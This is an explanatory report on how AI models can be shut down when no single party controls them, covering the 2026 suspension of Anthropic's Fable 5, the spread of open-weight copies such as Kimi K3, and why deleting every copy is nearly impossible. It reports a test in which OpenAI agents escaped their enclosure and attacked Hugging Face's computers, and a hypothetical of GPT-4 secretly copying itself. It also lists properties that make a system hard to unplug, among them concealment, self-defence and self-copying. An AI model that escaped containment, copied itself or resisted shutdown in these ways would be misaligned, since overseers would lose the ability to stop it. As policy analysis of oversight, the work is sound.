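# Shutting down AI systems that no single party controls

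## What does it mean to shut down an AI system, and who can do it?

Shutting down an AI system can mean ending one company's service, ending all use of a particular model, or ensuring that no available model has a given ability. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can end both its service and all use of the model with a single decision. Once it publishes the model as a file, it can end only its own service. If rivals offer similar models, the ability remains available in either case.

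### Weights, copies and agents

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs made of many connected processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Developers train the network by running it on enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes. The main phase of training keeps tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

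Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model. Running a model is called inference, and the chips and machine time that training and inference use are called compute. Running a single copy takes little compute compared with training. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments might lose the power to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of only a few chips. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An order to stop training therefore has to reach a small number of very large sites, while an order to stop use may have to reach many small ones.

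A closed model stays with its developer and perhaps some chosen partners, and everyone else sends requests to it over the internet. This gives the developer a good deal of power over how people use it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, lists the powers to monitor and limit use, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that vendors document, found that Anthropic may throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access for breaking its usage policy, and that OpenAI gives notice before it retires a model.

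An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. People often call such models open source, though most developers withhold the training code and data. The developer loses all its powers over a downloaded copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Their account is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models itself, helped write it.

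A host is a company or person that stores weights for download, as the website Hugging Face does, or runs a model for others. A derivative model is made by altering another model's weights, for example by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or compressing it to fit on cheaper machines. Someone can do this without the original developer's help or knowledge.

A model by itself only produces output. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat window, web access and filters. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running code or buying things. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous machinery, distinguishes between the model that requests an action and the program that carries it out. To send an email, for example, the model only emits a request, and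 an ordinary program with access to the email account sends the message. Whoever controls that program can stop the action by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model goes on to produce.

### One model and three aims

Alder, a hypothetical model, is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Its developer sells access for a year while keeping the weights private, then publishes them. A hospital group installs a copy on its own servers. A hosting company offers Alder to its customers at a lower price. A programmer in another country trains a copy to stop refusing requests, compresses it and posts it under a new name. Meanwhile, a rival laboratory releases its own model, which finds nearly the same flaws.

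Stopping a service means ending access to a model through one provider. Alder's developer can do that at any time, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026 after a US government directive. During Alder's closed year, this would have shut down the model entirely, since no copy existed elsewhere. After Alder's publication, it would not affect the hospital.

Stopping a model means ending the use of every copy of its weights, including modified copies. To shut down Alder, somebody would have to reach the hospital, the hosting company, the programmer, and everyone who downloaded it and told no one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI reversed an update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluation found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could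 not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it released as open weights and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Barnett thinks that even if every copy of a model were gone, it could be infeasible to prove this to other governments, including for models that were never released.

What counts as "the same model" needs careful definition. The programmer's renamed version is a derivative because it began from Alder's weights. If a competitor had instead trained a separate model on Alder's answers, a technique known as distillation, that model would have its own weights, so even a perfect recall of Alder would leave it running. Because distillation needs only outputs, other developers can use it to copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

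Stopping a capability means ensuring that no available model can do a given thing, in this case find flaws at Alder's level. Destroying every copy of Alder would not achieve this, because the rival's model would remain. There is also limited time to do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, and the later *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put the usual lag at only several months. If that gap holds, an ability that only closed models have today will be available in downloadable models within about a year.

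"Shutdown" and related terms have several of these meanings in laws and bills, so an official who orders a shutdown under one of them may be ordering much less than the public imagines. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a "full shutdown" as halting the training, the model and all derivatives under the developer's control. In Alder's case, that definition leaves out the hospital, the host and the programmer. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to keep the ability to stop inference, end access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. In the European Union's AI Act, Perez notes, "recall" covers both returning a system to its provider and disabling its use.

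### Exclusive control and commodity supply

Exclusive control is one party's power to stop every running copy of a system without anyone else's consent. Alder's developer has exclusive control if it can do this alone, even if a cloud company that rents it machines can also cut the model off. Keeping the weights closed does not guarantee exclusive control, because a partner may hold a copy on terms that the developer cannot enforce quickly, or a thief may take one. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

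Commodity supply is a market in which many sellers offer near-equivalent products, such as wheat, and buyers can switch between them at little cost. Whether AI models have become commodities depends partly on how users behave when a model disappears, but the definition shows why exclusive control of a model may not be enough to remove a capability. Before the rival's release, Alder's developer could have ended the service, the model and the public's access to the capability with one decision. After it, with Alder still closed, the same decision would have removed the model, but the rival would still have sold the capability. If an open-weight model has no close substitute, removing every copy would also remove the capability, but nobody is able to do that.

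### Who can refuse at each stage of supply

Many organisations stand between a chip factory and a person typing a question. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to identify links among about 9,700 organisations. In the paper, an organisation is upstream of another if it provides something the other's AI work depends on, and the recipient is downstream. A chokepoint is a stage that few parties control and that most use must pass through. The paper describes the supply chain as a network because a single company may run data centres, train models and sell applications. The table simplifies that network into six stages.

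| Stage | Who acts there | What they can refuse | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers and manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC | To sell more chips | Chips already in use |
| Data centres | Cloud companies; electricity suppliers | To rent machines, or to power them | Copies in other data centres or on private machines |
| Weights | The developer | To publish weights, or to go on running the model | Every copy that has left its hands |
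| Hosts | Download sites; firms that run models for others | To store the files, or to answer requests | Copies on other hosts and on private drives |
| Applications | Firms that build products and agents on a model | To connect the model to customers, accounts and tools | The model in everyone else's products |
| Users | People, companies, public bodies | To buy or use it; they can delete their own copies | Everyone else's use |

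Some of these refusals are much stronger than others. A chip maker's refusal works slowly, because it affects future purchases but not machines already installed. A data centre's refusal can take effect immediately. It also matters for open-weight models, because running one for large numbers of people still takes specialised hardware that few can afford and that mostly sits in central clusters, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out. The same paper warns that a network of scattered machines, each running a piece of the model, might offer no obvious place to intervene. Download sites have less control. When one deletes a file, casual users may give up looking, but a determined person can find a copy posted elsewhere.

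Users could matter to a shutdown if the law made them all refuse a model, even though they look like the weakest stage because each refusal removes so little. In a talk titled *Building an Off Switch for AI*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes a national register of advanced models, with a law against selling, buying or giving away any model that is not on it. The state would not need a police officer at every transaction, because private parties can do the checking, as banks already do with customers and employers do with work permits. If a model were struck off the register, every buyer would be legally required to refuse it. Hadfield concedes that some would cheat. The scheme works on legitimate trade and the investment that follows it, and the programmer with a private copy of Alder is largely outside its reach.

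Knowledge is also spread unevenly along the chain, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes. Developers know their models' failings but not how others will use them. Firms that build on a model adapt it to the settings where harm occurs, but often have less technical skill. Users know their own purposes but may know nothing about the model's failings. As a result, the party able to refuse is often not the one with a reason to do so.

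Control over agents is divided even further. Perez counts at least six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different parties usually control these. If the model's provider stops the model from answering, instructions the model has already issued may still be carried out. If a cloud company shuts down the server running the agent's program, someone can restart the program elsewhere. Halting the agent at any of the six places does not recall messages or payments it has already sent.

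### What makes a system hard to unplug

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* after officials at the British foreign ministry had put that question to him. He sets aside whether a machine would want to avoid being turned off and asks what makes any system hard to turn off, with examples that run from banks to invasive weeds. He arrives at six properties, any one of which may be enough:

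- **Rapidity:** the system gains power faster than people can react.
- **Imperceptibility:** people fail to see the power, or the harm, until too late.
- **Robustness:** the system has no single point of failure, so an opponent has to find every part and then deal with each.
- **Dependence:** people rely on the system, and turning it off hurts them.
- **Defence:** the system can act against those who try to stop it, or deter them.
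- **Expansion:** it copies itself, spreads or grows, which tends to bring the other properties with it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a similar but shorter list of reasons why a simple off switch may fail: distributed systems, human dependence and the difficulty of detection.

Sourbut's list mixes obstacles that come from the way people supply and use AI with obstacles that come from what a system does. Robustness comes almost wholly from the way AI is supplied. Engineers build spare capacity into any service that has to stay up, and publishing a model's weights creates far more of it without anyone designing it. Dependence also comes from supply and use. The hospital group has built its work around Alder and will object to losing it, and so will the companies that earn money from Alder. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website If Anyone Builds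 It, makes the same point about firms and their revenue. Sourbut asks who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it" refers to, and admits that he leaves the question mostly open.

Defence is nearest the other end. Sourbut has in mind a system that breaks into computers, acquires weapons or persuades people to protect it. Supply still plays some part, because companies can defend a product with lawyers and lobbyists.

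The remaining properties can also come from either the system's own behavior or what people do with it. A system might hide what it is doing, but a developer also loses track of a model once strangers run it on their own machines. A system might improve itself too fast for anyone to respond, but people can also download a model faster than its developer can decide to withdraw it. An agent might copy itself to new machines, but Sourbut observes that people will copy AI systems anyway, because software is so easy to copy.

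He sorts the six by who has a reason to want them. Developers have commercial reasons to build in robustness and, more or less, speed and dependence. A system would have its own reasons to acquire concealment, defence and expansion, and he expected these mostly from later, more self-aware AI. That order already looks doubtful, because in July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke out of their enclosure, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face's computers.

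The supply-side obstacles, however, can arise without any misbehaviour. Even if Alder stopped as soon as anyone running it gave the command, its developer would still have no way to give that command to the copy in the hospital.

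## How quickly can a model with one owner be turned off?

In June 2026, Anthropic cut off all its customers' access to two closed models less than five hours after the US Commerce Department ordered it to restrict them. It resumed selling the publicly available model nineteen days later. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news account, no government had previously forced a company to suspend general access to a model.

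### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it to look for flaws in important software.

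The trouble began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another subject, and then to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

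Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials first spent hours early on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without describing it. The company could instead have fixed the jailbreak, according to Herrera and Nolan, but it did neither in time.

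According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before making Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at about 8:50 p.m., if the timestamp on IsDown's copy, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is in Coordinated Universal Time, as it appears to be. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

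The shutdown took roughly nine hours from the ultimatum and a little over four and a half from the letter. Amodei and colleagues spent some of that time arguing with officials, and were still talking to them after learning that the export rules were coming. Nobody has published how long the technical work took, so the four and a half hours are best read as an upper limit on it.

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic took the concern to be the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gave Chinese access as a further reason and raised the possibility that China could copy the model through distillation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it.

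Anthropic complied but objected. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it, and had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It added that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government held every developer to this standard, new releases would more or less stop across the industry. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

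The government lifted its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*) but kept the ban on Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

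As conditions of the reversal, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic sends all blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the product users got back is somewhat more restricted than the one they lost.

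### Why an order about some users stopped the service for all

The order covered only foreign nationals, so it allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans. But under what officials call the "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as exporting the model. The order therefore covered a French engineer working in Ohio, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so any request it answered might have come from someone it was forbidden to serve.

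Many users never log in to Anthropic, which made sorting them even harder. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that might be sending employees' requests to the models, including software that adopts the newest model automatically. Here Anthropic's customer is a business, and the person whose nationality matters reaches the models through that business.

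Anthropic could restrict access far more selectively when it knew who its users were. Some weeks before the suspension, the government asked it to cut off one global telecommunications company from Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. The partial easing in June was also selective. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards and was in that sense more dangerous, and it went to a list of organisations that officials could approve by name. How narrowly a developer can stop a service depends heavily on what it has already recorded about its users.

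### What kept running, and where users went

All of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did rivals' models. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard those as national security threats, because none of them exceeded the standard Mythos had set.

No one has published data tracking individual users from Fable 5 to a competitor. The closest evidence is about programmers who stayed with Anthropic. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) treats the suspension as a natural experiment and examines code that people submitted using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Many of the tool's Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model, and kept the same account.

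OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to several hundred models from different companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), posted on a personal website, found that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of the launch to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while OpenAI's share rose from 2.9% to 4.5%. Anthropic's share had been 19.1% the week before the launch week, so about half of its fall reversed the launch-week rise.

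The largest gain went to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, which reached a 6.7% share. The suspension probably caused little of that gain. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same fortnight, as open weights and at a tenth of Fable 5's price, and would presumably have gained users anyway. The analysis also puts GLM's earlier share at zero, although its daily figures imply a share between 1% and 2%.

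Anthropic does not seem to have lost many business customers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses companies' spending records, found that 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, and *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's judgment that companies had not yet built it deeply into their work. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would be a much harsher test.

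### One owner, many installations

A closed model has one owner but usually runs in many places. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, uses GPT-4 as an example, which was OpenAI's leading model when the essay appeared. If an engineer discovered that GPT-4 was secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet, turning off ChatGPT would not be enough, because OpenAI also sold GPT-4 to programmers through several separate interfaces. These services ran in data centres around the world, so there could be dozens of systems to stop. Microsoft ran its own GPT-4 services, so it would have to act too. Both firms probably had more copies in internal experiments, perhaps with no complete list of them, and an engineer in a hurry could easily miss one.

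Anthropic faced a milder version of this on 12 June. It offered Fable 5 through four of its own products and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It could close its own products directly, but it had to ask Amazon to cut off access for Amazon's customers. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a copy of Amazon's notice to those customers, records that Anthropic had requested an end to access "for all users in all regions". Amazon posted the notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern Time, about four hours after the letter reached Anthropic.

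Further downstream, the web host Netlify ran a gateway that forwarded its customers' requests to Fable 5. Those requests were failing by early Saturday because Anthropic had stopped answering them, according to the Netlify notice copied in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). A reseller that only forwards requests loses the model as soon as its supplier stops, but a cloud company that manages its own customers' access has to cut them off itself. Amazon did so within hours, with a federal order behind the request. A partner might not move as fast on the developer's word alone, particularly if it doubted the reason or stood to lose money.

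The restart was also staggered. Anthropic reopened its own products on 1 July, and the three cloud services followed. An unrelated fault on 23 June stopped Claude on Anthropic's website, in its programming tool and in its interface for other companies' software, but not in Claude for Government (9to5Google, 2026), which also suggests that the installations are separate. An installation that keeps running when all the others fail may well need its own shutdown procedure.

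Anthropic's announcements were about customers and do not establish that every internal copy stopped. The weights certainly survived, since the model returned in under three weeks. During the suspension, Anthropic built the new classifier, and researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, which very probably involved running Fable 5 somewhere. The order was meant to keep the model from foreign users, so running it for these purposes did not make the order a failure. An order meant to halt a misbehaving model would have to cover test systems too, and someone would have to check them.

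### Withdrawals that developers chose

Developers have also withdrawn systems without being ordered to. OpenAI's reversal of its overly flattering GPT-4o update was fairly easy because the company could restore the previous version. ChatGPT kept working, so customers had little reason to object. A rollback like this requires an earlier version that people consider safe. It would not help if the problem were a capability that all the recent versions shared.

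Microsoft put Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter in 2016, and users soon learned to make it produce offensive messages. Microsoft turned it off after 16 hours. Second Thoughts recounts that about a week later, staff accidentally put it back online during testing. Tay posted about drugs, then got stuck repeating one message several times a second to more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft took it down again. The first shutdown had worked, but Microsoft had no safeguard against its own staff undoing it by mistake.

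Both companies had been publicly embarrassed, which gave them their own reason to act. According to the essay, companies are likely to be much more reluctant when the harm is uncertain and the product makes money. Shareholders, staff and customers all bear definite losses from a shutdown, while the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, is spread over everyone. Anthropic's conduct on 12 June partly fits this. It turned down requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, then disabled it the same evening once refusal could bring criminal penalties. It may also have been right about the jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to what the researchers had found. When a company refuses to pull a product, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is acting on sound judgement or self-interest,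 and the company may not be able to tell either.

### Whether the capability went too

If the government wanted to remove the ability described in Amazon's report, the suspension probably removed very little. Anthropic later tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to the models and Amazon's report could repeat the test.

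Officials were worried about more than those particular flaws. They thought Mythos-class models were stronger than any others available, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If that is right, turning off one company's service did stop customers from using the most capable hacking model on the market for two weeks, until the approved organisations got Mythos 5 back.

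This worked only because no rival was selling an equivalent. Sacks estimated that GLM-5.2, the main new arrival, was slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, which was itself weaker than Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was a stronger candidate, but in late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited it to approved partners and postponed its general release. The government was therefore holding back a likely substitute during the suspension, so nobody saw what customers would have done if an equally capable model had been freely on sale. The weights had also stayed with Anthropic and its partners. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, points out that the June order restricted access to a running service. It compares open-weight models with the encryption software of the 1990s, which spread despite American export rules because copying it cost almost nothing.

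## Can a model be withdrawn after its weights are published?

A developer can delete its own published copy of a model and ask hosts to delete theirs, but it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. Deletion makes a model harder to find, and the largest models are of little use without expensive machines. Use of a model can therefore fall substantially while the model remains available.

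The Chinese company Moonshot had eleven days in which it could still withdraw its model Kimi K3. It announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). In between, customers used K3 through Moonshot's own website, apps and programming interface. Moonshot had promised on its Kimi website to publish the weights by the 27th and was already helping other firms prepare to host them, but it could still have cancelled the release.

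### What happens to a published file

Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can no longer monitor that copy or revoke access to it. An update reaches only the people who choose to install it, and Casper and colleagues note that users can easily switch off any filters supplied with the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, therefore draws the main line between kinds of release at the point where the public can download the weights. The developer can still delete its own page, publish a corrected version and enforce its licence, although the later steps weaken those powers too.

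Once somebody mirrors a model's files by uploading them to another account or website, deleting the official page no longer ends public access. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released its weights. Any provider that runs the model itself needs its own copy.

Compression stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes the files smaller and the weights less exact. By 28 July, a person using the name GrEarl had posted a compressed version of K3 that took up 929 gigabytes instead of 1,561. GrEarl estimates in the version's notes, *Kimi K3 GGUF*, that the computing took 38.5 minutes and cost $7.66. GrEarl does not own a machine that can run the result, but another user loaded it on a cloud server the same day and got coherent answers. Nobody has measured how much the compression reduces the model's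 quality.

Compression also prevents the simplest way of searching for copies from working. A host can find exact duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Any change to a file changes its hash, so a search for the hashes of Moonshot's original files would miss GrEarl's compressed ones.

Further training changes a model's behavior, and some people use it to remove a model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the developer's safety tests then no longer describe the model people are using. A correction written for the original may not work on the altered version either. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. The merged model builds on several developers' work, and none of them has a clear claim to control it alone.

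Renaming a model hides where it came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) presents family trees drawn from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The trees depend on what uploaders recorded about each model's origins, and about a third of the models had no description page. Licences tended to become more permissive from a model to those derived from it, sometimes in breach of the original terms. Someone who downloads a model several generations down may honestly believe that it carries no restrictions.

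A developer cannot ask people to delete their private copies because it does not know who has them. Some people keep such copies because they expect the model to be withdrawn. 凤凰网's *Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数砸向全球，硅谷巨头看傻了* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the founder of an American start-up who called Kimi K3 a local version of Fable 5 and urged people to download it so that nobody could ever take it from them. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 less than four weeks earlier.

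### How many copies exist

Nobody knows how many copies of a popular model there are. Download counts, such as the more than three million a month for gpt-oss-120b, are a poor guide because many downloads do not produce a lasting copy. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) released the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They counted at most one download per user per day and still found many that reflected no real use. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running open models, download an old and little-used model. Download counts can also be too low, since a company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers.

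Public derivatives are somewhat easier to count. Laufer and colleagues found 146 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. People had made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, 13 by compression and five by further training. The other 128 all descended from just two of those 18. A host that removed those two early enough might have prevented most of the family, but removing them now would leave the 128 in place.

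In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the company 10a Labs counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safety training, along with 8,164 compressed versions of such models, an average of about 2.4 for each original. Other people made roughly 1,800 compressed versions of one maker's 192 models. The people who make the models and the people who compress them are mostly different, and 10a Labs saw no sign that they coordinate. Persuading a maker to withdraw a model would therefore not remove the versions that other people had posted.

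However, repackaging these models is more concentrated than making them. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions, so a host could remove a large share of them by closing a few accounts. One of the three, with 936 versions, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. More than 7,000 of the versions that 10a Labs counted remain, unless others have disappeared too, and people also distribute these models through other websites.

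### The arithmetic of removal

Suppose 100,000 copies of a model exist, which is about 3% of the monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b. If a worldwide effort removes each copy with a probability of 0.999, the expected number of copies left is 100,000 × 0.001, or 100.

The chance that no copy survives depends on whether the removals are independent, meaning that the fate of one copy has no bearing on the fate of another. If they are, and each of 100,000 copies has a 99.9% chance of being removed, the chance of removing them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. For even odds of removing them all, each removal could have only about a seven-in-a-million chance of failing.

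Any remaining copy of the weights can be copied again. If a single copy is left and the number of copies doubles every week, there will be more than 100,000 after 17 weeks.

In practice, removals are correlated. A host that deletes a model may delete thousands of copies at once, while a government that refuses to cooperate may protect thousands. Suppose the 100,000 copies fall into 100 groups of 1,000, and each group has the same 0.999 probability of disappearing entirely and otherwise survives intact. The chance of removing everything then rises to about 90%. The expected number of survivors is still 100, because a group rarely survives but leaves 1,000 copies when it does. Complete removal could therefore be realistic if a few cooperative organisations held every copy.

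Some copies are also much harder to remove than others, which makes withdrawal less likely to succeed. If investigators had removed every copy except ten that people deliberately hid, and had an independent, even chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all ten would be about one in a thousand. The number of copies originally distributed would hardly matter by then, because the outcome would depend on a few determined people. These numbers are invented, but a popular model very probably has more than ten users who would hide a copy.

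### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

An inspector can watch someone erase a drive and still not know whether undisclosed drives hold other copies of the weights. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, even for unreleased models.

Training creates many copies of the weights, because developers run the model on many chips at once and regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at different stages. An inspector would have to account for all of them. Tamper-proof training records would help, but they might miss some copies. Barnett notes that someone could extract weights through a side channel, which means inferring what a chip is computing from physical signs such as its power use. The developer has the easiest access to the hardware and may want to keep a copy. A thief may also have taken the weights before the inspection began.

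Barnett describes a government trying to convince a rival that it has destroyed a dangerous model. This requires much stronger proof than most disputes. A court dealing with an ordinary company might rely on access logs, sworn statements and the threat of penalties if a copy turned up later. These methods discourage lying, but they would not show that no copy existed.

Deleted files can also remain available. GrEarl replaced an early compressed version of K3 with a more accurate one and took the old version off the list of files. The old version is still in the page's history, where anyone who knows its revision number can get it.

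### What it takes to run a stored model

A stored model does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of a suitable machine. The memory must hold all the weights and still have room for the requests the model is answering.

K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters. According to Moonshot's description of the model, reproduced on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, they are stored in a four-bit format called MXFP4. At half a byte each, they would take up about 1,400 gigabytes. The published files are larger. Willison gives their size as 1.56 terabytes, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured 1,560.94 gigabytes.

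Part of the difference comes from the format, which adds an eight-bit scaling number to every block of 32 weights. By GrEarl's count, the parts of K3 that GrEarl compressed most heavily contain 2.72 trillion weights. If these are the weights in the four-bit format, they take up about 1,445 gigabytes, including the scaling numbers. The remaining 60 billion would add 120 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, for a total of 1,565 gigabytes, which is within half a percent of the measured size.

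K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights to produce each token, a word or part of a word. This reduces the calculation required but not the memory, since K3 may use different weights for the next token.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends running K3 on eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. Spheron, another cloud company, puts the combined memory of eight B300s at 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves about 743 to spare. Eight of Nvidia's earlier B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes, about 25 too few for the original files, though enough for GrEarl's compressed version. Hyperstack also got K3 running on 32 older H100 chips, which it rents out for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for 30 days. These are minimum configurations, and the installation guide in vLLM's *Kimi K3* advises using several machines to serve real traffic.

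A small model with eight billion weights takes up about four gigabytes when each weight is stored in four bits, so it fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

| Model | Size of files | Machine that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with 8 billion weights, at four bits each | About 4 GB | Laptop |
| Kimi K3, compressed by GrEarl | 929 GB | Server with eight B200 chips |
| Kimi K3, as released | 1,561 GB | Server with eight B300 chips, or four servers with 32 H100 chips in total |

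K3 is easy to store, but few people own a machine that can run it. Small models don't need such a machine, and they make up much of what people modify. In the collection that 10a Labs studied, 41% of the models had between three and eight billion weights. The models that are hardest to keep people from running are therefore generally less capable than K3. Governments could stop a large model by restricting access to the machines it needs only to the extent that they control chips and data centres.

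### Why use can fall while copies remain

Most people who want to use a model of K3's size depend on a host, because sharing a machine is much cheaper than renting one alone. Most of the providers Willison saw charged $15 per million output tokens. At 50 tokens a second, one user would receive 180,000 tokens in an hour and pay $2.70, plus a charge for input. Renting Hyperstack's 32 chips for the same hour would cost $64. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* estimates that a host serving many users at that speed spends about $0.10 per million tokens, input and output combined. If every host stopped offering K3, most of its users would lose practical access to it, although the files would still exist.

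Convenience also matters for models that people could run themselves. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications that use models without safety training. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a catalogue that installs a model with a single command, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications began to multiply as Ollama matured, several months before the supply of such models surged. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that removing a model from a convenient catalogue would discourage many casual users.

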